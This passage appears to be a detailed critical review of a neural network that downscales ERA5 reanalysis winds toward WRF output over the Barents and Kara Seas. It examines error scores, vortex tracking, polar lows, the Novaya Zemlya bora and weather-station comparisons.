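The network receives no map of terrain height or surface roughness, even though the mountains of Novaya Zemlya cause the bora. The researchers omitted both to prevent overfitting over land, which happens when a network fits patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. A terrain map is the same every hour, so the network could use it to identify each location and memorise a typical correction there.

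They also omitted a land mask, a map that marks each point as land or sea. They considered it redundant because the gaps in the sea surface temperature data already show where the land is. The network can therefore still identify places. For example, the outline of Novaya Zemlya appears in the same position in every input, and WRF's winds around it show the effects of the ridge. The network can probably learn from these that an east wind over the island is often followed by stronger wind on its western side, even without data on the height of the mountains.

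The network may not work as well elsewhere. Höhlein and colleagues trained their networks on smaller parts of their region to keep them from simply learning which corrections belong to which location, and they tested terrain height and a land mask as additional inputs. The Arctic team used the full map of the same region every time. This is reasonable for a tool intended only for the Barents and Kara Seas, but training this way gives no reason to expect good results along another coast. The paper also does not compare versions with and without terrain, so it is unknown whether leaving terrain out helped.

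The seven variables also don't include ice cover, even though the ice edge is where cold air first meets open water. The network can locate the edge only indirectly, mainly from very low air temperatures and sea temperatures near freezing.

The network processes each hour separately, without using data from earlier hours. A single map doesn't show whether a cyclone is growing or decaying, and small eddies in WRF may depend on events several hours earlier that have left little trace in the current ERA5 map. The loss function also doesn't require consecutive maps to be consistent, so a small feature could appear in one hour and vanish in the next. But processing hours separately makes the network simpler and lets it work through an archive in any order.

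Golikov (2024) presented networks that correct a series of forecasts together and also take the time, the coordinates and a land mask as inputs. Those networks have a different purpose, which is to correct near-surface wind and temperature using ERA5, weather stations and satellite measurements, but they show that the MIPT network's single-hour design was a choice.

In the second round of review, a reviewer asked why the team had used both sea surface temperature and 2 m air temperature, which are closely correlated, but not the temperature at 850 hPa, noting that a bora changes temperature as well as wind. The team thanked the reviewer for an idea for further research and explained that the largest temperature contrast in a bora is between the sea surface and the air just above it. Because the bora is very shallow, its effect on temperature might not appear at 850 hPa, or might appear only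 after a long delay.

The reply is convincing for the bora. It also answers the point about correlation, because the difference between two similar temperatures can be informative even when each one alone adds little. The case is weaker for polar lows, which depend on a layer of cold air several kilometres deep. The 2 m temperature gives no direct information about the depth of that layer. A measurement from 850 hPa would help distinguish a shallow layer from one deep enough for a storm to develop.

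## How closely do its winds match WRF?

In 2023, the test year, the network's surface winds were closer to WRF's than interpolated ERA5 winds were, but most of the original difference remained. Rezvov and colleagues compared interpolation and all three versions of the network with WRF's hourly maps. RMSE gives large errors extra weight, while the mean absolute error counts every metre per second equally. Lower is better for both. Higher is better for SSIM and PSNR, two scores from image processing.

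| Score against WRF, 2023 | Interpolation | MSE-all | MSE-UV850 | MSE-UV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m wind speed, RMSE (m/s) | 1.743 | 1.470 | 1.409 | 1.442 |
| 10 m wind speed, mean absolute error (m/s) | 1.112 | 1.088 | 1.045 | 1.060 |
| 850 hPa wind speed, RMSE (m/s) | 2.205 | 2.185 | 2.059 | 2.717 |
| 850 hPa wind speed, mean absolute error (m/s) | 1.756 | 1.684 | 1.583 | 2.041 |
| 2 m temperature, RMSE (°C) | 3.059 | 2.309 | 5.790 | 7.868 |
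| 2 m temperature, mean absolute error (°C) | 2.023 | 1.634 | 4.025 | 5.757 |
| Sea-level pressure, RMSE (hPa) | 1.657 | 0.908 | 3.210 | 3.471 |
| Sea-level pressure, mean absolute error (hPa) | 1.344 | 0.713 | 2.692 | 2.610 |
| 10 m wind, SSIM | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| 850 hPa wind, SSIM | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.307 | 0.227 |
| 10 m wind, PSNR | 19.001 | 21.010 | 21.960 | 22.571 |
| 850 hPa wind, PSNR | 16.739 | 17.859 | 20.610 | 20.694 |

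### Fewer large wind errors

MSE-UV850, the version the team chose, reduces the RMSE of the surface wind by 19% but the mean absolute error by only 6%. This suggests that the network mainly reduces the largest errors and leaves the ordinary ones almost unchanged. For example, if nine points have an error of 1 m/s and a tenth has an error of 5 m/s, reducing the 5 to 3 lowers the mean absolute error by 14% and the RMSE by 27%.

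The ratio of RMSE to mean absolute error supports this reading. It is about 1.25 when errors follow a normal distribution. The ratio is 1.57 for interpolation, which means a minority of points or hours have very large errors, and 1.35 for the network. The paper does not show where the large errors are, but mountains and coasts are likely, because ERA5's terrain is too smooth there. Such errors tend to recur whenever the wind blows from the same direction, so a network can learn them easily. Training on squared error also favours improvements in RMSE over those in mean absolute error.

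At 850 hPa the pattern is reversed, and RMSE falls less (7%) than the mean absolute error (10%). Interpolation's ratio of RMSE to mean absolute error is 1.26 there, so it has no comparable group of very large errors. This would make sense if terrain causes many of the surface errors, since terrain affects the wind less at 1.5 km.

Adding the average difference between WRF and ERA5 at each point to every ERA5 map might achieve part of the 19% without a neural network. The paper does not include this simpler baseline, so it is unknown how much the network improves on a fixed correction.

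The wind errors in the table measure only speed, so a wind of the right speed from the wrong direction counts as having no error. The table also omits the average bias, so it doesn't show whether the network's winds are generally too weak or too strong.

The network's correction removes about a fifth of the RMSE. These scores therefore give little support to TASS's phrase "generally comparable", so the evidence for it has to come from other tests, such as the vortex statistics.

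### The cost to temperature and pressure

The network trained with MSE-UV850 produces much less accurate temperature and pressure maps than interpolation does. The RMSE rises from 3.06 to 5.79°C for temperature and from 1.66 to 3.21 hPa for pressure. Because this loss includes neither variable, the network adds arbitrary corrections to reasonable ERA5 maps.

MSE-all, which includes every variable in the loss, lowers the temperature error by 25% and the pressure error by 45%. It improves the wind less than the chosen version does, lowering the RMSE by 16% at the surface and by only 1% at 850 hPa. The chosen version is a wind model, so ERA5 or MSE-all is a better source for temperature and pressure.

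MSE-UV concentrates on the surface wind alone, yet its surface wind errors are slightly larger than MSE-UV850's. Learning the wind at both heights may help the network recognise weather systems that affect both. But their RMSEs differ by only about 2%. Retraining the same network from different starting weights could change the RMSE by that much, and the paper gives only one set of scores per version.

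### Two scores from image processing

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps inside a small window that slides across the grid. It combines how closely their averages, variation and patterns match, and identical maps score 1. For the surface wind, MSE-UV scores 0.438 and the chosen version, MSE-UV850, scores 0.404. The team gave more weight to the 850 hPa wind, where MSE-UV850 leads by 0.307 to 0.227, because they search for vortices at that level.

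All of these values are far below the perfect score of 1. For the surface wind, the chosen version closes only about 5% of the gap between interpolation and a perfect score. However, SSIM was designed for photographs. *Pointwise and Complex Quality Metrics in Atmospheric Modeling* (Rezvov, Krinitskiy and Borisov, 2024) reported growing concern about using it for weather maps, partly because researchers choose the window size arbitrarily.

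The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the mean squared error with the square of the highest value in the data, on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / MSE)

MSE-UV also has the best PSNR for the surface wind. But with the same peak value and the same averaging, PSNR must rank the versions in the same order as RMSE, and in the table it does not. At 850 hPa, MSE-UV has both the largest RMSE and the best PSNR. Either the team calculated the two scores differently, for example by averaging PSNR hour by hour, or the table contains a mistake. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the PSNR values are weak evidence for any version.

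### How much fine detail the network adds

An energy spectrum separates a wind map into waves of different lengths and gives the kinetic energy at each wavelength. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the wind speed. A map that is too smooth has too little energy at short wavelengths.

Rezvov and colleagues calculated the spectrum of MSE-UV850's surface winds over the whole grid for 2023. It is closer to WRF's spectrum than ERA5's is, especially at short wavelengths, so the network has added fine structure that was missing from its input. The team published the spectral curves but did not quantify how much of the gap between ERA5 and WRF the network closes.

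A spectrum doesn't show where gusts occur, so the curve could look the same if every gust were in the wrong place, or if the added detail were random noise of the right strength. Noise is an unlikely explanation here, because it would raise the squared error that training reduces.

It is harder to tell whether the new detail lies over the sea, where polar lows form, because the spectrum covers land and sea together. Over land, the same mountains and coasts produce similar wind patterns hour after hour. *Intelligent Shanghai Typhoon Model (ISTM)* (2025) describes a U-Net that sharpened ERA5's 10 m winds over a region of land and ocean. The U-Net added some terrain-related features over land, but its winds remained too smooth, particularly over the ocean. A separate spectrum for the open Barents Sea would show whether the Arctic network has the same weakness.

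### Why a misplaced storm scores badly

Suppose WRF has a small storm in one place and the network puts an identical storm 50 km away. A point-by-point score counts this mistake twice, because the wind is too weak at the correct location and too strong at the wrong one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A map with no storm has only the first error.

Its size depends on the scale of the weather feature. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* gives a formula for a wave of amplitude A in the wrong position:

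MSE = A²(1 − cos φ)

Here φ is the displacement as an angle, with 360° for a full wavelength. Leaving the wave out altogether gives an average squared error of A²/2. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) applies the formula to waves around the globe, but the same calculation works for a displacement of 50 km on a regional map:

| Wavelength | φ | Squared error, compared with leaving the wave out |
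|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 9° | 2% |
| 500 km | 36° | 38% |
| 200 km | 90° | 200% |

A position error of 50 km hardly matters for a large weather system, but for a polar low 200 km across (roughly one wavelength), a full-strength storm 50 km out of place scores twice as badly as no storm.

The same penalty lies behind the blurring that squared-error training causes. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how much blurring minimises the error. Let the true variations have a standard deviation of 1 and the predicted ones a standard deviation of σ, with a correlation of ρ between them. The expected squared error is then:

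σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The error is smallest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, the best choice is to show the variations at 60% of their true strength, which gives an error of 0.64. Showing them at full strength gives 0.80, and leaving them out gives 1. The same reasoning applies at each wavelength. Small features are usually harder to place correctly, so training weakens them most. Energy depends on the square of strength, so in this example it falls to 36%.

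A network trained this way should therefore have less small-scale energy than WRF. Interpolated ERA5 is also smooth and avoids much of the double penalty, so the network could have achieved its lower RMSE only if many of its corrections were roughly right in place and strength. But RMSE does not measure how realistic the resulting storms look. Rezvov and colleagues acknowledged that point-by-point scores do not capture spatial structure, and they also compared the vortices in the three datasets.

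Other ways of training reduce the smoothing. Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast, a global AI weather model, with a loss that no longer rewards weakening features whose positions are hard to predict. In its five-day forecasts, the smallest scale with realistic variability fell from about 1,250 km to 160 km. Tropical cyclones became stronger and more realistic, with no loss of accuracy in their positions. The method relies on a mathematical decomposition of the whole globe, so a regional model like the Arctic one would need a different decomposition.

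Diffusion models instead start from random noise and remove it step by step, so they can generate several sharp maps that could all fit the same coarse input. In *IPSL-AID* (2026), a diffusion model reproduced fine wind detail over South America that a U-Net had smoothed away. This advantage may be smaller than it looks in such comparisons. In *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026), Legasa, Doury and colleagues argued that a U-Net trained on mean squared error is a weak competitor, at least for rainfall. They tested two diffusion models against stronger alternatives, and no method's range of predictions consistently included the most extreme rainfall.

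### What a match with WRF means

The RMSE of 1.743 m/s for interpolation measures how much ERA5 and WRF disagree. It would equal ERA5's actual error only if WRF were perfect. The disagreement comes partly from small-scale detail that ERA5 lacks and partly from larger-scale differences that arise because the Global Forecast System, not ERA5, drives WRF.

Many researchers avoid this mixture. Legasa and colleagues made their coarse input by averaging the fine model's output, so the two maps of each day agreed on the large-scale weather. *Machine learning emulation of precipitation from km-scale UK regional climate simulations* (2024) describes the same choice, made because weather features in a global model and a regional model do not always line up and a direct mapping between them is "very noisy". *EnScale* (2025) keeps the global model's data as input but corrects the large-scale mismatch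 first, then adds detail in a separate step.

The Arctic network both adds detail and adjusts for systematic differences between ERA5 and WRF, and the pressure scores suggest that these differences are substantial. Sea-level pressure varies smoothly, so missing detail can hardly explain an average disagreement of 1.34 hPa between ERA5 and WRF. MSE-all nearly halves this disagreement, probably by learning a systematic difference between the two. Some of the improvement in wind may have the same cause. The team could have measured this by averaging WRF's winds to ERA5's resolution and comparing the two, but the paper doesn't include such a test. If WRF's winds are systematically too strong somewhere, a network scores better by reproducing that error.

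In *Review No. 2*, the second reviewer asked why WRF's output served as the truth instead of the data used to start WRF. The choice is reasonable, since the starting data are coarser than 6 km and would have given the network less detail to learn. But the reviewer also asked whether the team had checked WRF on the reanalysis grid or compared its results with its starting data, and the published reply answers neither question. The paper cites earlier studies in which WRF simulated strong Arctic winds well, but those studies do not establish the accuracy of this run.

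Krinitskiy has also worked in the opposite direction, correcting WRF. *Towards the Statistical Correction of High-Resolution Weather Forecasts from the WRF Model* (Golikov, Krinitskiy and Vanovskiy, 2024) describes ERA5 as accurate but coarse, and WRF as detailed but with systematic errors. The aim was to bring WRF closer to ERA5 while keeping WRF's small-scale features. *Bias correction for numerical weather prediction with artificial neural networks* (Golikov, Krinitskiy and colleagues, 2025) also covers correcting WRF, using observations, over the Barents and Kara Seas. The loss used there includes a term that preserves fine detail, and the Arctic downscaling network has no such term.

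The two approaches are compatible if WRF has the better small-scale structure and ERA5 the better average values. The ideal target would then combine them, and moving the whole wind field towards WRF would improve its small-scale structure but worsen its average values. WRF's finer grid does not guarantee that it is closer to the real wind. In the Kara Sea, *Evaluation of the wind speed and wave heights simulation* found that a regional model with a grid of about 3 km reproduced winds about as well as ERA5, while adding spatial detail near the coast.

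## Does it reproduce the storms themselves?

When scored point by point, a map with a well-formed storm in slightly the wrong place can do worse than a map with no storm. Rezvov and colleagues therefore also searched the wind maps for vortices and compared their number and peak winds. By this measure, the network's maps are much closer to WRF's than ERA5's are. They contain nearly the same number of vortices as WRF's and almost twice as many as ERA5's. But the comparison ignores where and when the vortices occur, and very few of them are storms.

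### How the team found vortices

The team started its search with the wind at the 850 hPa level, where surface friction distorts the flow less than at 10 m. At every grid point, they calculated the Rortex criterion, a measure of rotation from a 2018 paper by Liu and other fluid dynamicists.

Vorticity, an older measure, indicates how fast the wind would spin a small paddle wheel floating in it. A straight wind that is stronger on one side of the wheel would also spin it, even though the air is not circling. Rortex removes this effect and keeps only the part of the motion in which air turns like a solid disc.

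The calculation uses the velocity gradient tensor, a matrix that describes how the wind changes in each direction. Where air is circling, the matrix has one real eigenvalue, whose eigenvector gives the axis of rotation, and a pair of complex ones, λcr ± iλci. If ω is the vorticity around that axis, the strength of the rotation is:

R = ω − √(ω² − 4λci²)

For a flat map with a west–east wind u and a south–north wind v, this reduces to a subtraction:

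R = ω − s

ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y

s = √((∂u/∂x − ∂v/∂y)² + (∂v/∂x + ∂u/∂y)²)

The quantity s measures how strongly the wind deforms a patch of air. If s is at least as large as ω, there is no circling motion and R is zero. These formulas apply to anticlockwise rotation, the direction of cyclones in the Northern Hemisphere. Clockwise rotation gives a negative R. Three simple flows show the difference between vorticity and Rortex, in units of 10⁻⁴ per second:

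| Flow | ω | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air circling like a solid disc, 2 m/s faster for every 10 km from the center | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The same vorticity with some deformation | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Straight wind, 4 m/s stronger for every 10 km to one side | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The team looked for vortices wherever R was not zero, and the paper mentions no minimum strength. Even a very weak swirl therefore counts if it is large enough and lasts long enough.

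A program called DBSCAN then grouped the rotating points into separate vortices. It treats a point as part of a dense region if about 20 rotating points, including the point itself, lie within five grid cells (30 km). A circle of that size contains 81 grid points, so roughly a quarter of them must be rotating. Dense regions that touch become one group, points on their edges join them, and the program discards isolated points as noise. It grouped cyclonic and anticyclonic points separately.

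The team also discarded groups of fewer than 40 points, a rule from earlier work by Koshkina, Gavrikov and Gulev on vortices over the North Atlantic. Forty points cover 1,440 km², the area of a circle about 43 km across. Rortex picks out only the core of a vortex, where the air turns like a solid disc, so the whole vortex can be much larger.

### From hourly groups to tracks

The tracking program marks a vortex's center at the point where R is strongest. In the next hourly map, it searches for peaks in R within 1.5 times the group's effective radius and takes the closest one as the new center. It does not use the vortex's previous direction or speed. The team kept only tracks lasting at least three hourly steps and excluded a strip five points wide along each edge of the map.

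Small, fast vortices are hard to follow this way. According to Rezvov and colleagues, large cyclones move about 40 to 70 km an hour, which is little compared with their width. Mesocyclones can move a distance similar to their own size between two maps, and they change direction more often. If the effective radius is that of a circle with the same area as the group, the search distance for the smallest vortices is only 32 km. A vortex of that size moving at 40 km/h would move out of range between maps, and the program could lose it or start following a neighbouring vortex instead.

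The published paper does not define the effective radius. The original manuscript described a method for finding the edges of a vortex and estimating its radius, and in *Review No. 2* the reviewer asked the authors to justify the method and measure how well it worked. The authors removed the description, explaining that they no longer assessed the sizes of vortices. But their tracking method still depends on a radius, so an error in the radius could split one vortex into several tracks.

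### Almost twice as many vortices as ERA5

| Dataset | Tracks | Difference from WRF |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5, interpolated | 15,193 | −13,479 (−47%) |
| WRF | 28,672 | |
| Network | 29,435 | +763 (+2.7%) |

The paper gives these as the totals for 2023, while the slides by Rezvov and Krinitskiy label them 2022–2023. If the slides are right, about half of the period falls in the validation year, and the yearly totals are about half as large. The paper's text also introduces a comparison for both the training and test years, but its table has figures only for the test year.

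Rezvov and colleagues concluded that ERA5 underestimates small-scale atmospheric activity in this part of the Arctic by about half. A different minimum vortex size would probably have given a different gap, because the smallest core that counts covers only one and a half ERA5 cells, while ERA5 shows features at full strength only if they are about 250 km or larger. Interpolation cannot restore the vortices that ERA5 misses.

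The network's total is a stronger result. The network turned maps with 15,193 tracks into maps with 29,435, although it was not trained to match the number of vortices. Training on squared error tends to smooth out small features, which could easily have left the total well below WRF's. However, the count has no minimum strength, so a vortex that the network has weakened still counts in full.

The network processes each hour separately, so a vortex might disappear from one map and return in the next. This flickering could also have inflated the network's total. If it breaks a 12-hour track into three shorter ones, the total rises by two without any additional vortex. Flickering can also lower the total, because the tracking program drops pieces shorter than three steps. Comparing track lengths would show whether flickering broke up the tracks, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

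### A weaker match for the strongest winds

The team also measured the surface wind inside each vortex. For every hour of a track, they calculated the median wind speed in the group of points and the 95th percentile, the speed that only the windiest 5% of points exceed. They then took the highest value of each along the track, which gave two peak winds per vortex.

For both measures, the distribution of peak winds in the network's maps for 2023 is close to WRF's, and closer than ERA5's is. The team also compared the distributions with quantile–quantile plots, which pair the speeds at the same rank in two datasets, such as the two medians. If the distributions are identical, all the pairs lie on a diagonal line.

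The network's tracks lie close to the line except at the highest wind speeds, where they are still closer to WRF than ERA5's tracks are. The team presented these results as graphs and did not quantify the remaining gap.

According to the slides, ERA5 underestimates both median and extreme wind speeds in these vortices. The network brings them closer to WRF but does not match it at the highest speeds, so its strongest vortices are presumably still too weak. Training on squared error would be expected to cause this.

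The top 1% of WRF's tracks is the most important part of the distribution for a tool that news reports described as predicting extreme weather. It contains only about 290 vortices, and the other 99% can match almost perfectly even if these are wrong. A good match at ordinary speeds is also a poor guide to the extremes. *Extreme Wind Speeds in the Atlantic Sector of the Arctic* found that winds over the Barents, Norwegian and Greenland Seas generally follow the Weibull distribution, a standard statistical curve, but that the highest and rarest speeds depart from it significantly.

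In June 2026, Krinitskiy told TASS that "the intensity of these hazards is reproduced realistically", which he considered important for wind power and maritime safety. The evidence is better for wind power, because a wind farm's yearly output depends mostly on common wind speeds, while ships and platforms are most at risk from the rare speeds where the match weakens.

### The same number does not mean the same vortices

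The team described the vortex statistics as more reliable than point-by-point scores. The statistics avoid penalizing a misplaced storm twice, but only because they ignore position. A vortex over the Kara Sea in March counts the same as one over the Barents Sea in November.

The paper does not report how many of the network's tracks matched a WRF track in place and time. If, for example, 20,000 did, the network would have missed 8,672 of WRF's vortices and produced 9,435 that were not in WRF, but the totals would still differ by only 2.7%.

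In the published test, only the totals and most of the wind distribution were close to those of WRF. The test did not measure whether individual vortices matched, so it cannot confirm TASS's December 2025 statement that the network's vortices "almost completely coincided" with WRF's. Checking that would require a matching rule based on distance and time, like the one Stoll used for polar lows.

The wind errors at 850 hPa, the level where the team searched for vortices, are indirect evidence of how well the network reproduces storms. Its output contains 14,242 more tracks than ERA5, but its RMSE at that level is only 7% lower. If most of the added vortices had the right position and strength, the RMSE might have fallen further. But many of them may be too small and weak to affect the average much, so the RMSE can't establish whether they are accurate.

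A perfect match with WRF would not be a reasonable goal, because another WRF run with slightly different starting data would probably put some of the smaller vortices elsewhere. A realistic set of vortices in slightly different places could be good enough for studying how often strong winds occur, but a ship's captain needs to know about the storm that is actually on the route.

### Few of the vortices are storms

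Forecasters record about 12 to 14 clear polar lows a year across the Nordic and Barents Seas. WRF's total is about 2,000 times as high if it covers one year and 1,000 times as high if it covers two. Some of the difference comes from definitions:

| | Vortex in the team's count | Polar low |
|---|---|---|
| Size | core of at least 1,440 km², about 43 km across if circular | 200 to 1,000 km across |
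| Duration | at least three hourly maps | 6 to 36 hours |
| Surface wind | no minimum | around 15 m/s or more |
| Rotation | cyclonic or anticyclonic | cyclonic |
| Location | land or sea | sea |

The sizes and durations for polar lows are from Levkovskaya's slides. Many of the vortices in the count are probably eddies behind mountains and headlands or small swirls along weather fronts. Others may be the cores of large cyclones, since the count has no maximum size. The paper does not separate cyclonic from anticyclonic tracks, or tracks over land from those over sea.

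Polar lows make up such a small share of the track count that the network could miss every one in the test year, or double their number, and the total would barely change. The network's surplus of 763 tracks is more than 50 times the yearly number of clear polar lows.

The paper's two abstracts may have contributed to the confusion. The Russian one refers to the life cycle of "mesoscale structures", while the English one uses "mesocyclone", a much narrower term. In June, Krinitskiy likewise told TASS that the vortex tracking had proven the network's ability to capture polar mesocyclones. But the published statistics cover vortices of all kinds and compare only two measures of peak wind, not how long the vortices last, how large they grow or how fast they develop.

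The reviewer in *Review No. 2* asked how accurately WRF and the network reproduce polar mesocyclones, given how much of the manuscript was about them. The published reply does not address the question.

The team could answer this question with a separate list of polar mesocyclones identified from satellite images. Krinitskiy, Verezemskaya and colleagues (2020) had already worked on finding such storms in *Machine learning methods for the detection of polar lows in satellite mosaics*. The team could then check how many of the listed storms appear in the network's maps and how strong they are there. This would also test the network against observations, not only against WRF.

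### Wind at 850 hPa and wind at the surface

The second reviewer objected to the vortex search on the grounds that the 850 hPa wind is not near-surface wind. The authors replied in *Review No. 2* that this wind was auxiliary and that the more complex tests, including the vortex statistics, were based on how well the network reproduces the surface wind.

That is true of the peak winds, which the team measured at the surface, but not of the number of vortices, which depends entirely on the wind at 850 hPa, 1.5 km up. The 2.7% figure is therefore evidence about the wind at that height. A polar low is several kilometres deep and should rotate clearly there, so 850 hPa is a sensible level for finding one.

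It is much less suitable for the Novaya Zemlya bora, which is shallow. In WRF's average cross-sections of boras, Koshkina and colleagues found that the strong-wind pattern changes at a height of about 1.5 km, close to the level where the team looked for vortices. A bora is also mainly a straight wind down a slope. Its edges have strong vorticity because fast air lies next to slower air, but Rortex is designed to exclude this kind of flow.

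*Review No. 1* asks whether polar cyclones and boras are really coherent structures, and what makes them coherent. The question is easier to answer for a polar cyclone, which is a rotating storm, than for a bora. The vortex counts provide almost no information about how well the network reproduces boras, so the evidence for that comes from a single case.

### The polar mesocyclone of February 2022

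The paper's examples of a polar mesocyclone and a bora are both from mid-February 2022. The mesocyclone, about 600 km across, was over the Barents Sea on 14 and 15 February. The team took the case from *Using a composition of convective instability indices* (Petrichenko, Kalmykova and colleagues, 2023), which describes an automatic system for predicting where such storms will form in the Russian Arctic.

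Rezvov and colleagues compared maps of the surface wind at 08:00 UTC, when the storm was most developed. The paper's text gives the date as 14 February, but the caption gives 15 February. The later date is probably correct, because the slides also give it and include a satellite image of the storm from 07:45 that morning.

All three datasets contain the mesocyclone. Compared with ERA5, the network reduces the area of strong wind off the Kola Peninsula and changes the wind direction north-east of the peninsula, which the authors judged correct. It also adds a lot of detail over land, including the Kola and Kanin Peninsulas, Kolguyev Island and Novaya Zemlya.

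The example shows that the network can keep a storm from its input and adjust the winds around it, but not that it can reveal a storm ERA5 missed. Part of the improvement here was a smaller area of strong wind, so the network does more than raise wind speeds everywhere.

This storm was also easier to reproduce than most polar lows because it was 600 km across, much larger than the size below which ERA5 begins to weaken features. The team also kept WRF close to the Global Forecast System analyses for features larger than 500 km, so WRF and ERA5 were likely to agree on the storm's position.

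### The bora of the same week

The bora lasted from 14 to 17 February. Koshkina and colleagues had already used a bora from that month to demonstrate their method for finding boras automatically. The method compares the wind along the western coast of Novaya Zemlya with the wind over the Kara Sea on the other side. It detects a bora if both of these conditions hold for at least 24 hours:

- Over more than 30% of the area, the wind blows within 45° of straight across the ridge.
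- The median wind speed on the western side is at least 30% higher than over the Kara Sea.

If two boras are less than 36 hours apart, the method counts them as one, because a passing cyclone often suppresses a bora for a while without ending it.

In WRF, the bora began in the north of the archipelago and weakened as it spread south. In ERA5, it began several days later, only in the south, and with weaker winds. Koshkina and colleagues attributed the difference to ERA5's coarse terrain and to its hydrostatic model, which restricts how cold air can accelerate down a slope. The coarse terrain would explain why ERA5 had the bora only in the south. The land there is 100 to 150 m high, compared with up to 1.5 km in the north, so smoothing it makes little difference.

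Like WRF's map, the network's map for 08:00 UTC on 15 February clearly shows the bora over the island and along the Barents Sea coast. The network also brings wind speeds along the Kara Sea coast closer to WRF's. If the bora began several days late in ERA5, the network produced it from an ERA5 map in which the automatic method would not yet have found one. This is the paper's best support for Krinitskiy's statement to TASS about storms that other approaches miss, at least when the other approach is ERA5.

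The team also calculated the energy spectrum of the surface wind inside a rectangle around the bora. The network's spectrum is closer to WRF's than ERA5's is, especially at short wavelengths. This comparison is more informative than the one for the whole grid because it covers only the area where the bora occurred. The paper gives the period as 14 to 17 February, while the slides give 14 to 16 February.

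The network is better suited to the bora than to polar lows. The bora always occurs on the same side of the same mountains, about 25 times a year, so the seven training years would have included roughly 175 of them. The network could learn from these what usually happens there when cold air crosses from the Kara Sea. Polar lows are rarer and can form in many places, so good results for the bora don't show that the network can reproduce polar lows.

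If the captions are right, the maps of the mesocyclone and the bora show two parts of the network's output for the same hour, out of 8,760 in the year, so the two examples are not fully independent. Both examples fall in the validation year, so a case from 2023 would have been a cleaner test.

Koshkina's method could provide many more cases. It needs only the 10 m wind, which is what the network was built to improve, and Koshkina and colleagues had already applied it to ERA5 and to WRF for the whole archipelago:

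| Boras, 2015–2023 | WRF | ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number per year | 25.1 | 19.8 |
| Days with a bora per year | 98.3 | 57.1 |
| Average duration (days) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Average maximum wind (m/s) | 22.9 | 14.8 |
| Wind speed, 99th percentile (m/s) | 35.5 | 22.6 |
| Duration, 99th percentile (days) | 13.5 | 8.0 |

ERA5 shows most of the boras, but they are much too weak compared with those in WRF. The WRF run in the table may differ slightly from the one used to train the network. The years, grid and starting data are the same, but Koshkina and colleagues reported using no convection scheme, while Rezvov and colleagues listed a modified Kain–Fritsch scheme.

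The 2025 paper does not include a column for the network. The team has the expertise to add one, since Gavrikov is an author of both papers and Koshkina joined the network's developers for their May 2026 talk. There are about 25 boras a year, so even the single test year would give a useful sample. The comparison would show whether the network raises the maximum wind from ERA5's 15 m/s to something close to WRF's 23 m/s.

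## How does it do against real measurements?

Rezvov and colleagues checked the network's winds against weather station measurements over three days in February 2022. They also ran a wave model on its winds and compared the results with wave heights recorded at sea in autumn 2020. In both tests, they evaluated WRF against the measurements too, instead of using it as the reference. The network's errors are close to WRF's or smaller, but ERA5 has the smallest error at one of three stations and at one of two wave instruments.

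### Three days at three weather stations

The station test covers three days from the validation year, 13 to 15 February 2022, when the polar mesocyclone crossed the Barents Sea and the bora began. The paper gives results for Malye Karmakuly, on the western coast of Novaya Zemlya, and Bugrino, on Kolguyev Island. Rezvov and Krinitskiy's slides, presented three days after the paper came out, replace Karmakuly with Kanin Nos, a cape on the Kanin Peninsula. The slides give no dates for the test, but their figures for Bugrino match the paper's, so they presumably cover the same period.

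Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. A constant error doesn't affect it, so predicted winds that are always 5 m/s too strong can still have a correlation of 1 with the measurements.

| Station | Wind speed score | ERA5 | WRF | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malye Karmakuly | RMSE (m/s) | 7.31 | 8.24 | 4.77 |
| | Correlation | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
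| Bugrino | RMSE (m/s) | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| | Correlation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Kanin Nos | RMSE (m/s) | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| | Correlation | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The paper concludes that the network's errors at the stations are comparable to WRF's and smaller than ERA5's, even though ERA5 uses station observations. The result from Kanin Nos contradicts the claim about ERA5. The team did not explain why it changed stations, but the change doesn't make the network look better, because it removed the station where the network had its largest advantage.

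WRF was further from the measurements than ERA5 at both Karmakuly and Kanin Nos. This matters because, in the rest of the paper, a map counts as better if it is closer to WRF.

All three datasets did badly at Karmakuly. *Evaluation of the wind speed and wave heights simulation*, by Myslenkov and Platonov (2023), reports errors of up to 15 to 20 m/s there in another regional model and attributes them to the bora and the indented coast. The nearest grid point can also be several kilometres from a station, and a model may treat it as sea when the station is on land. Myslenkov and Platonov cite an official Russian standard that wind forecast errors should not exceed 4.5 m/s. The network's typical error at Karmakuly was slightly above that.

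Three days are far too short to rank the datasets. If the stations supplied a reading every three hours, as in the archive that Myslenkov and Platonov used, each RMSE is based on only 24 readings. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the 95% margin of error on each RMSE would be about 28%, which is more than the network's 24% advantage over ERA5 at Bugrino or ERA5's 9% advantage over the network at Kanin Nos. The real margin is probably wider, because a storm that arrives two hours late in a model causes errors in several readings in a row. Comparing the datasets reading by reading could narrow the margin, but the paper gives only the overall scores. The difference at Karmakuly is large enough to stand out, but it comes from one bora at one station. The team added the number of stations and the period to the paper after the second reviewer asked for them in *Review No.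 2*, but did not explain why they chose these stations.

ERA5 is hard to beat at weather stations. Myslenkov and Platonov compared ERA5 and their regional model, which has a grid of about 3 km, with measurements from 14 stations in and around the Kara Sea. They used 488 readings from each station, in September and October 2012 and again in August and September 2014. ERA5 had an average RMSE of 2.05 m/s in the first period and 1.75 m/s in the second, compared with 2.25 and 2.15 m/s for the regional model. They pointed out that ERA5 takes in observations while their model did not, and that the double penalty for misplaced features raises a fine-grid model's error.

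### How a network trained on WRF can beat WRF

At Karmakuly the network's error was 42% smaller than WRF's, which seems odd because the network was trained to imitate WRF. The paper does not discuss why, but there are at least three possible reasons.

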